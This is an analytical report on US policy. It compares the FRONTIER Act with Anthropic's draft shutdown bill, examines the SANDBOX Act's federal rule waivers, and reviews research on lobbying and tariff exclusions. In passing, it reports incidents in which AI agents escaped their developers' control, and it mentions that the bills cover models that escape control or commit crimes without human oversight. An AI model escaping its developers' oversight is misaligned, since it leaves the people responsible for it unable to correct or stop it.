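The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the Secretary of Commerce explicit power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In October, Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

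| | June 2026 letters | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| On what standard | None published | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm from one of three causes |
| Who can release it | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, who must do so once the risk has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions; courts can review the order | Presumably the court |
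| Outside evaluators | None required | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce, but self-certified |

The two standards are similar, and both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft covers only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

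Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The 18-day restriction in June would have fitted within a single provisional order, but Lutnick would have had to state his basis and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy.

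The bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied on foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could cite the same grounds and probably avoid the new procedure.

The other weakness is in the coverage thresholds, such as the 10^26 training operations that make a model a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a new under secretary raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so every change would exempt more developers from the law. The under secretary must consider advances in efficiency, but these let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

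Anthropic's draft would give officials much less discretion to stop a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

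### A regulated firm's draft

Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. It would let developers choose self-certified evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects those evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Developers would hire their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act too, but Commerce could revoke the license of an evaluator that approved unsafe models. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Because Anthropic's version also never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators, only Congress could tighten its rules.

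Anthropic says the draft would put into law a policy framework it published in June and let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". During the June shutdown, it had asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had by then faced both the Pentagon's ban and Lutnick's letter, so it had concrete reasons to want a judge involved. A judge also cannot trade a model's release for an unexplained promise about future ones, which would protect Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

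The draft is weak evidence of capture so far, because nobody has enacted it, but it shows that a regulated firm wanted a narrower power than the one already before Congress. Whether the narrower power would harm the public depends on whether it is worse for an official to shut down a safe model or for a dangerous model to stay available while a judge hears the evidence. The June letters make a mistaken shutdown look likely, but a harmful delay looks more likely since the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

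Under either bill, a firm could still lobby Commerce not to act, because evaluators who report an imminent risk cannot force it to. An official who decides not to act issues no order, so the FRONTIER Act's reports to Congress might never reveal that decision.

Anthropic has made concessions since October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would change. On November 30 Amodei proposed letting states pass stricter rules. He also proposed a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching improvements in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Officials would not have to show that a disaster was imminent to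 use this power.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress. Leading senators of both parties have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies seek waivers of existing federal rules.

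## The SANDBOX Act and waivers of federal rules for AI companies

Most AI products in the United States need no permit of their own, but they must comply with ordinary federal rules, such as those on lending, medical devices and vehicle safety. On September 10, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for waivers of those rules. A regulatory sandbox is a program in which companies test products under official supervision for a limited time, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is not a regulator, would run the bill's sandbox.

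### The case for waiving old rules

Many federal rules are older than the technology they now govern. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, cites a think tank's complaint that transportation rules often assume a human operator, which could slow the arrival of self-driving cars and drones. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

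The survey does not show how many rules are obsolete, because an old rule can still be a good one. But R Street's argument does not depend on that number, because officials can find out whether anyone still benefits from a rule by suspending it for a few companies and watching the results.

Cruz mostly argues that the United States must beat China in AI, which is an argument for deregulation in general rather than for a sandbox. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, includes praise for the bill from Meta, Dell, the chip designer Arm and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft said only that it looked forward to working with the committee on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already asked the administration to lower regulatory barriers, according to Claims Journal (2025). None of this shows that a company wrote any of the bill's clauses.

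### What a company could ask to have waived

The bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), covers practically every federal agency rule, including those Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, as well as guidance documents. An applicant needs a product, service, business model or production method that uses AI at least in part. A meatpacker that controls its production line with AI could therefore ask for a waiver of federal limits on line speed, provided it explained why it needed one.

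The critics' best argument against the bill is its breadth. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Revolving Door Project that earlier sandboxes usually covered "very specific niche regulations". Cruz's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, concedes that the British program he cites as the original model was narrowly tailored to financial technology. Utah, which opened a sandbox for all industries in 2021, is a closer precedent, though a state can waive only its own rules.

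In Barron and Rakoff's terms this would be a big waiver. It falls short of their "biggest waiver" because it cannot set aside statutes.

### One application, from filing to approval

A hypothetical lender uses an AI model that approves and refuses loans but cannot explain its decisions. A real company in this position could well apply for a waiver, since Kraus reports that the Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the requirement that lenders explain a refusal.

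The lender would have to name each rule it wanted waived and say why. It would need a business that is incorporated or based in the United States, or a plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It would also have to disclose any criminal convictions of its directors and senior managers and explain how the benefits of its plan outweigh the risks.

The bill defines both sides of that comparison in the applicant's favor. A plan can qualify as beneficial if it helps consumers, creates jobs, expands economic opportunities or advances AI. It can also qualify if it makes the applicant's own business more efficient, so the lender could cite the wages it would save.

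Agencies also weigh risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the bill limits to "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A family that loses a mortgage because of a faulty model suffers no physical harm to its property, so its loss would count only if officials treated the lender's conduct as unfair or deceptive.

These definitions would also make capture harder to detect. Carpenter and Moss identify capture by a shift away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The Act would list the company's gain among the reasons to approve a waiver, so an official who gave that gain great weight would be following the law.

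| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the application to each agency concerned | OSTP | 14 days |
| Approve or refuse | Head of each agency | 90 days; the agency may request one 30-day extension |
| Decide an appeal against a refusal | Director of OSTP | 60 days |
| Provide a written agreement | Director of OSTP | 45 days after approval |

If nobody appeals and the agency does not ask for changes, the lender should have its agreement within 179 days (14 + 90 + 30 + 45). If several agencies have jurisdiction, each decides whether to waive its own rules, and the company can get a partial waiver.

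Each agency must seek advice from the private sector and technical experts and show that it considered what they said, but it does not have to invite public comment on individual applications. The public could comment only on OSTP's general procedure and its criteria for assessing risk. Borrowers might therefore learn of the lender's waiver only when the lender posted the required notice on its website.

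An agency that refuses a waiver must explain how it could cause harm, how likely the harm is and why a partial or modified waiver would not solve the problem. If the agency recommends changes instead, the company has 60 days to revise its application, and the agency then has up to 60 days to review it. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, said in its endorsement that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". This is fair, because although the applicant must first make a case for the waiver, the agency must justify a refusal in writing and by a deadline.

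### When the agency says nothing

If the agency misses its deadline, OSTP must presume that the agency does not object and "may proceed with the application". This is a form of deemed approval, in which an agency's silence past a deadline counts as consent.

Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* goes further and overstates the bill by claiming that it would "automatically grant" waivers after 90 days. OSTP may proceed at that point but does not have to, and no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with both OSTP and the head of the agency. The bill does not specify what happens if an agency that never replied also declines to sign. The company could argue that the agency's presumed consent is enough, while the agency could argue that the signature requirement lets it block the waiver.

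A deadline especially protects small companies, because an agency can otherwise defeat an application by ignoring it until the applicant runs out of money. But an agency may miss a deadline because it has too few staff. In August 2025, BIS had a backlog of thousands of license applications after losing employees. A rule like this one would have presumed the agency's consent to those applications. The SANDBOX Act doesn't limit how many applications companies can file, so the risk would grow as more companies applied.

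### The White House override

If the consumer finance regulator refused the lender's request, the lender could appeal to the director of OSTP, who would approve the waiver if he decided that the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. The director could therefore override any agency's refusal, as Public Citizen rightly says. He alone would judge whether the company had dealt with the risks, though he would have to file a record and explain how it had done so.

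In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, Nabil (2025) objects that OSTP has neither the enforcement powers nor the expertise of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. He supports AI sandboxes but would rather have each regulator run its own. Under Cruz's design, a company that failed to persuade an agency's experts could try again with an official who works directly for the president. One White House office would also be much easier to influence than a dozen agencies.

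The OSTP director could also apply for a waiver himself whenever he believed it would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refused, he would write a statement in reply and then rule on the refusal, so OSTP could, as Kraus puts it, decide whether to approve its own appeal.

Any company could apply to use a waiver that OSTP had started, provided it met OSTP's requirements and signed an agreement. This partly answers the charge of favoritism. Nabil worries that the bill would reward companies with access and leave their competitors bound by the waived rules, which could happen when a company requests a waiver for itself. Meta praised the bill for a scope that would benefit "not just a select few", which describes the waivers OSTP starts. Those waivers are fairer to competitors, but they remove the rule for far more of the market.

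Anyone who challenged an override in court would first face a dispute over whether it counts as a final decision. The bill's list of decisions that courts may treat as final includes an agency's record of its decision and OSTP's approval of a renewal, but it does not clearly include the director's decision on an appeal. If the agency never replied, there might be no agency record to challenge either.

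### Two years that can become ten

The first term lasts two years and the company may request up to four two-year renewals, so a waiver can last up to 10 years. The program would end 12 years after OSTP established it. A waiver that began in the program's first two years could last the full 10 years, while one that began seven years in would have only five years left before the program ends. The bill does not explicitly say that waivers still in force would end with the program, though that seems to be the intention.

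Nabil says that waivers could last up to twelve years, but that is the life of the program, and no single waiver could last that long. A company could get close to twelve years only by filing a new application at the end of its tenth year under a waiver, which the bill does not forbid.

Renewal would be the normal outcome, because OSTP "shall grant" it unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is violating its agreement and cannot correct the problem. Huawei's temporary license, by contrast, continued only if BIS decided each time to extend it. Under the SANDBOX Act, the agency whose rule is at stake would have no vote on renewal.

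Ending a waiver early would be even harder. OSTP may revoke one if the company breaks its agreement and fails to fix the violation within 30 days, a period OSTP can extend. The bill does not let OSTP or the agency revoke a waiver simply because the product has hurt people. If the lender kept to its agreement but its model rejected qualified borrowers, the waiver could continue until its term ended, unless the agreement included a condition about such errors.

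### The laws that still apply

Under the SANDBOX Act, while a company keeps to its agreement, the government cannot bring a civil or criminal case against it for violating the waived rules, fine it, or suspend its license on those grounds. The company must still follow statutes, state laws and any rule it has not had waived. At a hearing on the day he introduced the bill, Cruz said that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else" (Insurance Journal, 2025), which is true except for the waived rules.

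Some statutes would protect people more than others. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, so the hypothetical lender would still have to provide one even if OSTP waived the rule that spells out how. Other statutes contain little detail and require an agency to set the standards. If OSTP waived those standards, a company could comply with the statute while doing little.

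Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for a court order. The clause that guarantees this does not mention punitive damages or cover suits by workers or competitors. Companies would also remain liable for any crime that the waiver did not expressly identify.

In return for the waiver, a company would accept several duties:

- It must follow the agreement's terms for reducing the risks that the agency identified.
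- It must tell OSTP and the agency within 72 hours about any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice.
- It must warn consumers on a public website, where applicable, that the product is still in testing and may not work as intended.
- It must keep records and report to OSTP 40 days into the waiver, 30 days after its halfway point and 30 days before each term ends.

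Branch's complaint that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects" has some support here. A notice on a website is much weaker than consent, and a borrower who never visits the page would not know that the lender was running an experiment. The regular reports also go only to OSTP, so the agency that knows the subject best would have no right to them.

James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform writes in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that OSTP could grant exemptions "with little transparency, accountability, or oversight". The bill provides for more transparency than he suggests. Each year OSTP would have to send Congress the names of the companies with waivers, the rules it had waived, the number of consumers affected, any harm to the public and "all applicant, Director, and agency materials". ECRA, by contrast, normally keeps chip license applications confidential. Researchers who obtained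 the reports could compare companies that got waivers with those that did not, although companies would not have to disclose trade secrets publicly. Goodwin's criticism about accountability is stronger, because the office that grants the waivers would also report on how well they had worked.

### From a waiver to permanent repeal

Every May, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" listing rules that it thought Congress should amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could then introduce a joint resolution to make the changes for everyone, and Congress would have 60 legislative days to finish considering it. If a committee did not act within 10 legislative days, the resolution would move forward without the committee. The House would debate it for two hours and then vote.

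Kraus reads this procedure as ruling out a filibuster, so that a simple majority in each chamber would be enough. The text only partly supports this reading, because it bars debate on the Senate's motion to take up the resolution but sets no time limit for debate on the resolution itself. Opponents could probably still filibuster the resolution. The Congressional Review Act, which Congress uses to overturn recent rules, prevents this by limiting debate to 10 hours.

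The contents of the message are a bigger concern. One clause ties the message to evidence from the sandbox, but another directs OSTP to list any rule it believes Congress should repeal "for any reason". A third requires OSTP to explain why Congress should amend or repeal each rule that OSTP has waived or refused to waive. Including the refusals may be a drafting mistake, but as written, if OSTP refused a waiver on safety grounds, it would have to argue against the rule that kept people safe.

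Americans for Tax Reform supports the bill and said it would help "make a list of every dumb rule standing in the way". Public Citizen objects to the same feature. Nabil has the opposite complaint, that annual messages and votes in Congress are too slow and cumbersome to improve the rules. He wants regular evaluations that lead agencies to revise their own rules.

The evidence would also be weak. Companies choose whether to apply, and a careful company is more likely to look safe without a rule than the careless ones the rule was meant for. Participants also write the reports. Neither problem would matter much if OSTP used the results to adjust a rule and then monitored the effects, but both matter more for repeal, which would apply to every company at once.

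If Stigler is right, a company that profits from its waiver might prefer renewing it for ten years to having the rule repealed, because repeal would also free its competitors from the rule.

### Sandboxes that have already run

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and more than 50 jurisdictions have since copied the idea. Nabil reports that by late 2021 the British program had admitted more than 100 companies and Hong Kong's more than 200, while Arizona had admitted 11, Hawaii 16, and several other American states none. A Utah sandbox for legal services, which let companies with no lawyers as owners fill in forms for customers, accepted 31 in its first year. Nabil attributes Utah's higher uptake to its clearer eligibility rules and its regulator's steady involvement.

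These figures suggest that most companies will not bother with a small state program. They are a poor guide to demand for the SANDBOX Act, which offers relief from almost any federal rule and for much longer than the six months to two years that most financial sandboxes allow for testing. They also count only entrants, so they cannot show whether regulators learned anything or changed a rule afterward. Regulators mostly did neither in the federal program Nabil examined, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sandbox, which the bureau used to reassure individual companies rather than to revise its rules. The bureau closed the program in 2022 under President Biden and announced in 2025, under President Trump, that it would take applications again.

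Utah has since applied the idea to AI. A 2024 law lets a state office sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with an AI company. The agreement can lower the company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before the state fines it. The law set an initial term of 12 months with one possible extension, so an agreement could last at most about as long as a single term under Cruz's bill. Nabil thinks it is too early to know whether the states' AI sandboxes will attract many companies or improve any rules.

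Sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act are much stricter than Cruz's. The Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one, originally by August 2026. A company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authorities, who supervise the work and advise it on how to comply. If it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, they will not fine it for violating the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The authorities can suspend the testing if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company in Cruz's sandbox could ignore the waived rules and keep selling its product.

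### The bill in December 2026

Cruz's bill has not advanced, even though he chairs the committee responsible for it. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. In December 2025, more than 80 groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged Congress to reject the bill, according to CADE's *Civil society coalition urges US Congress to reject SANDBOX Act exemptions*.

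The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then hold at least 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Cruz will lose his chairmanship.

The White House also asked Congress to create AI sandboxes in March 2026, as Mondaq's *White House unveils national AI legislative framework* reported. The same month, Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill that would let any business, whether or not it uses AI, seek waivers of federal rules. According to congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026), an office inside the White House's regulatory review bureau would run the program, and companies could use the waivers to test products and expand their facilities.

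## Exclusions from US tariffs, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have compared companies that won tariff exclusions with companies that were refused them, which they cannot yet do for waivers under the SANDBOX Act. Since 2018, American companies have filed more than 150,000 requests for exclusions from two sets of tariffs, and the government posted both its approvals and its refusals.

### Two programs with different tests

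Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate against unfair foreign practices. Starting in July 2018, USTR imposed tariffs on four successive lists of Chinese products, at rates that eventually ranged from 7.5% to 25%. Companies complained that they could buy some of these products only from China, so USTR let them apply for exclusions.

The other program covered steel and aluminum. In March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum under section 232, the national security law he later used for the January 2026 semiconductor tariff. The Commerce Department ran the program, and BIS did much of the reviewing.

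| | Section 301: Chinese goods | Section 232: steel and aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | USTR | Commerce |
| Who could apply | Importers, trade associations and other interested parties | Companies that used the metal in the United States |
| Main criteria | Supply outside China, severe economic harm, importance to China's industrial programs | Whether US producers could supply enough metal of adequate quality |
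| Role of objectors | Anyone could comment within 14 days, and the applicant had 7 days to reply | Anyone could object, and domestic mills often did |
| What the agency published | Requests, comments and decisions | Requests, objections and decisions |
| Who could use an exclusion | Any importer of the product | Usually only the applicant |

USTR had much more discretion than Commerce. Commerce mostly had to determine whether an American mill could make the metal. USTR weighed several factors and treated none as decisive, so it could approve a request that showed severe harm even if the product was available outside China.

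### How USTR handled 53,000 requests

*U.S.-China Trade* (2021), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, counts about 53,000 exclusion requests between 2018 and 2020, more than 10,000 of them from a single company. The Office of the US Trade Representative refused 87%, mostly because applicants had not shown that the tariff would cause severe economic harm. By the end of 2020, importers had paid almost $71 billion in these tariffs and avoided about $14 billion through exclusions.

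For the later lists, a first reviewer spent 10 to 15 minutes on each request and a second spent 7.5 to 15 minutes. Most of these reviewers were contractors. USTR's general counsel then reviewed their recommendation. If they recommended refusal, the request also went to the Trade Representative, who made the final decision.

GAO examined 16 case files and found that USTR had no written instructions on how to consider several requests from one company, and that reviewers handled them differently. Another file did not explain the final decision, because USTR's procedures left unclear whether anyone had to write an explanation. Sixteen files are too few to show how common such problems were. Poor records make it hard for USTR to rule out favoritism, though they don't prove it occurred. The agency agreed to document its procedures fully.

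An applicant's chances also depended heavily on which tariff list its product was on, according to *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025), which compiles figures from USTR's records and lobbying disclosures.

| Tariff list | Requests | Approval rate | Approval rate for applicants that lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (July 2018) | 10,813 | 32.8% | 33.1% |
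| 2 (August 2018) | 2,869 | 37.4% | 62.8% |
| 3 (September 2018) | 30,283 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 4A (September 2019) | 8,780 | 6.6% | 10.3% |

Overall, companies that lobbied had 22.4% of their requests approved, compared with 12.9% of all requests. On the first list, though, there was almost no difference. It is also unclear from the raw rates whether lobbying helped or whether companies with better cases were more likely to lobby.

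### Donations and the odds of approval

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether politics affected USTR's decisions. They needed financial data that only publicly traded companies publish, which left them with 7,015 of the roughly 53,000 requests. USTR had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 1,024.)

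The researchers measured political ties mainly by companies' lobbying spending and campaign contributions in the 2016 election cycle. The contributions came from companies' political action committees, which pass money from employees and other associates to candidates. The researchers chose 2016 because companies could not have been responding to tariffs that began two years later. They divided each amount by the company's total assets so that large companies would not stand out merely because they spend more on everything. In a separate test, they looked at companies whose lobbyists had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it.

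They then compared approval rates, holding constant each company's size, profitability, research spending, capital investment and industry, along with the product type and tariff list. A further version, which added stand-ins for USTR's own criteria, produced the estimates below. A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average.

| Difference between requests | Change in the chance of approval |
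|---|---|
| One standard deviation more in contributions to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more in contributions to Democrats | −3.40 points |
| One standard deviation more in lobbying | +2.15 points |
| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Finished product rather than a part | −1.71 points (not statistically significant) |
| Product in "Made in China 2025", China's plan for high-tech industry | −67.3 points |

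For a company with an average 14.6% chance of approval, the extra Republican contributions would raise that chance to about 18.5%, and the extra Democratic contributions would lower it to about 11.2%. These changes are large relative to the average, but the industrial policy criterion mattered far more. Fotak and colleagues call their estimate of its effect almost implausibly large and explain that USTR practically never approved products on the Chinese plan.

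They estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals, about a tenth of the number that would otherwise have been granted. Because some companies gained approvals and others lost them, politics may have changed the outcome of many more than 94 requests.

The pattern for contributions held in many checks, including when the researchers left out Republican-leaning states or the industries that give most to Republicans, and when they controlled for how many people a company employed. Contributions to senators on the Finance Committee, which oversees trade, were more strongly associated with the outcome than contributions to politicians in general. Personal donations by a company's top executives showed the same partisan split. The effect of lobbying was less robust, and it was no longer statistically significant in several versions of the analysis.

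### Favoritism or a bargain

Fotak and colleagues conclude that the administration rewarded its supporters and punished its opponents' supporters, an arrangement they call quid pro quo. They draw this conclusion because officials' need for information, which might explain why they favor companies that lobby, cannot easily explain the effect of Democratic contributions. A 2016 donation to a Democrat has no bearing on whether a company can buy a motor in Vietnam, so an official who only wanted facts would have no reason to hold it against the applicant.

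The evidence for favoritism is much stronger than the evidence for a bargain. Nobody in 2016 could have agreed to trade a campaign contribution for relief from a tariff that did not yet exist. The timing fits better with an administration helping its friends afterward. That would still be a serious abuse, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry intended to shift policy. Contributions to Trump's inauguration also fit the theory poorly. They were the most direct way to support the new president, but the researchers found no link between them and approvals.

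Section 301 exclusions were also a poor way to reward a particular company, since its competitors could import the same product without the tariff. USTR sometimes exempted a whole customs category and sometimes only a specific product within it. With a narrow enough description, though, an exclusion open to every importer could in practice benefit only one.

News reports give examples of political help but don't prove that it worked. Meco, a Tennessee company that makes grills, spent $40,000 on lobbying and received several exclusions, although its parts fell under the Chinese industrial plan. Members of both parties intervened for applicants. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote on behalf of a textile maker, and Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, supported an exclusion for empty coffee pods.

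Fotak and colleagues also used share prices to estimate what approval was worth. In the five days around the announcement, an approved company's shares rose about half a percent more than expected, or about $51 million for the median company. The gain was about 2% for companies whose contributions made approval unlikely and roughly zero for those with favorable ties, which suggests that investors had already expected well-connected companies to be approved.

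The paper multiplies a gain of $51 million by 1,022 approvals to reach a total of $57 billion, but the product is about $52 billion. The total may also be too high because USTR announced approvals in batches. If a company won several exclusions on one day, the calculation may count the single rise in its share price several times.

### Why steel looks different

Fotak and colleagues ran a similar test on 14,671 requests for steel and aluminum exclusions, almost 89% of which Commerce had approved. Neither contributions nor lobbying was measurably associated with the outcome, but the number of objections and the availability of an American substitute were. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that Commerce's program was more transparent and had an inspector general to oversee it.

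Transparency may have helped, but comparing the two programs cannot isolate its effect. USTR also published requests and let the public comment on them, and the programs differed in other ways. Commerce had a narrower question to decide, and it approved so many requests that political ties had little room to improve an applicant's odds. However, steel exclusions usually benefited only the applicant, which should have made them better political favors than USTR's exclusions. The absence of a link between political ties and approvals at Commerce is therefore surprising and counts in its favor.

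However, the test covers only the companies that requested exclusions. The most powerful interests in the steel program were the mills that objected to those requests. If a mill used political connections to make its objection more effective, the request would fail, and the failure would appear in the statistics as an effect of the objection, which is an official criterion.

There is some evidence for this possibility. In 2019 Commerce's inspector general issued an alert about officials' contacts with interested companies outside the public record. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes it as a finding that domestic steel and aluminum makers exerted "improper influence" over an opaque and confusing process. The alert's title is more cautious and refers to communications that "suggest" improper influence. Even so, the suspected influence arose in the program that Fotak and colleagues use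 as their clean comparison, and on the side they did not measure. The inspector general made the contacts easier to discover but did not prevent them.

### Lobbying as information

Yan offers a more favorable account of lobbying over tariffs on Chinese goods. In this model, a company knows better than the government how much harm a tariff would do. It can pay a fixed cost to lobby, which gives officials an imperfect signal of that harm. Companies with little at stake do not lobby, so officials also learn about the harm from a company's decision to lobby.

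In the model, the government first sets the tariff, knowing that some companies will lobby, and later uses their signals to choose which requests to approve. Yan calibrated the model to about 50,000 requests, choosing values for its unknown quantities so that its results would match observed tariffs, lobbying and approvals. Yan then calculated what would have happened if nobody had been able to lobby.

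Without lobbying, the average tariff in the model is 24.3%, and the government approves 4.8% of requests. With lobbying, the tariff falls to 20.7% and the approval rate rises to 7.9%. The tariff falls because a higher one would push more companies into paying for lobbyists, a cost the government takes into account. Exclusions also go more often to products for which the tariff does the most damage. Overall, lobbying reduces the welfare losses from the tariffs by about 18%.

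The model assumes much of what Fotak and colleagues dispute. Its government has political priorities, such as protecting domestic producers, and lobbying can inform the government but cannot change those priorities. The 18% therefore estimates how valuable lobbying was if it worked this way, and is not evidence that it did. Part of the gain also depends on USTR having chosen lower tariffs because it foresaw the lobbying, which Yan infers from the model and not from any record of USTR's reasoning.

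USTR did need information, though. Reviewers who spent less than half an hour on a request had to rely mainly on what applicants told them. A lobbyist who could explain why a factory needed a particular Chinese valve might have improved the decision.

A related study of the whole exclusion process by Chor and colleagues, summarized by Yan, finds that exclusions acted as a safety valve that let the government set higher tariffs. Barron and Rakoff similarly argue that a waiver clause can make a stricter law possible, although they were writing about Congress and no legislature voted on these tariffs. Exclusions could encourage higher tariffs while lobbying over those exclusions pushed tariffs back down somewhat, so the two findings are compatible.

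Other researchers identified companies whose lobbying reports from 2018 to 2020 mentioned the China tariffs and matched them to all 52,746 exclusion requests. This measures the relevant lobbying better than a company's total spending in 2016 does. Lobbying on the tariffs raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points, roughly doubling it, though most requests from these companies still failed.

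The benefit went overwhelmingly to big companies. Among goods producers, lobbying added about 4 points for small firms, too little to distinguish from chance, but about 40 points for large firms and 45 for very large ones. It did almost nothing for companies that owned subsidiaries in China. The researchers argue that officials favored companies with many American workers because they wanted to grant few exclusions while limiting the damage to the American economy.

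That may be a sensible way to run the program, but it supports Epstein's worry about firms without resources. A small importer could lose its whole business to a tariff and still find lobbying useless.

### Where the applicants were

Another way to look for political bias is to compare approvals by county. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that USTR was 10% more likely to approve requests from a county where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. If this is a relative increase, it would raise a 13% chance of approval to about 14.3%. They also considered which companies chose to apply and how legitimate their requests were.

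The study of lobbying on the tariffs, by contrast, found that companies in states Trump had won comfortably seemed to get slightly less out of lobbying than companies elsewhere, and that swing states had no advantage. The two results may not conflict, because this one concerns the effect of lobbying and the other concerns the overall chance of approval. This study also uses states rather than counties, and a company in Austin, Texas, was in a Republican state but a Democratic county.

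Even a firm link between votes and approvals could have several explanations. Officials may have rewarded Republican voters. They may also have tried to help places hurt by Chinese retaliation, which earlier research found did the most harm in heavily Republican counties. The second motive is still political, but its aim would be to repair damage from the trade war. It cannot explain the results on contributions, which remained when Fotak and colleagues excluded Republican states.

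### What could settle the disagreement

All the studies of lobbying find that it was associated with more approvals, but they disagree mostly about why. Yan's model leaves out campaign contributions, and Fotak and colleagues do not test whether better information made the tariffs less harmful. Both could be right if lobbyists informed officials while contributions biased them.

The studies conflict more directly over how much partisanship mattered. The study of lobbying on the tariffs found no sign that contributions to Republicans made lobbying more effective. But it tested whether contributions strengthened lobbying, while Fotak and colleagues tested whether contributions helped on their own. One sample also included private companies, while the other had only public ones.

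Ownership of Chinese subsidiaries could explain some of the disagreement. If companies with factories in China also gave more to Democrats, an apparent penalty for their donations might really be a penalty for investing in China. The main controls that Fotak and colleagues describe do not include this ownership, and adding it would be a simple and valuable check.

USTR's internal database could provide much better evidence because it contains the recommendations that reviewers made before requests reached senior officials. If the Trade Representative approved Republican donors' requests against the advice of two reviewers far more often than similar requests from Democratic donors, that would be strong evidence of favoritism by senior officials. If lobbying mainly supplied facts, its effect should appear earlier, in the reviewers' analysis, and the approved companies should turn out to have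 faced greater harm.

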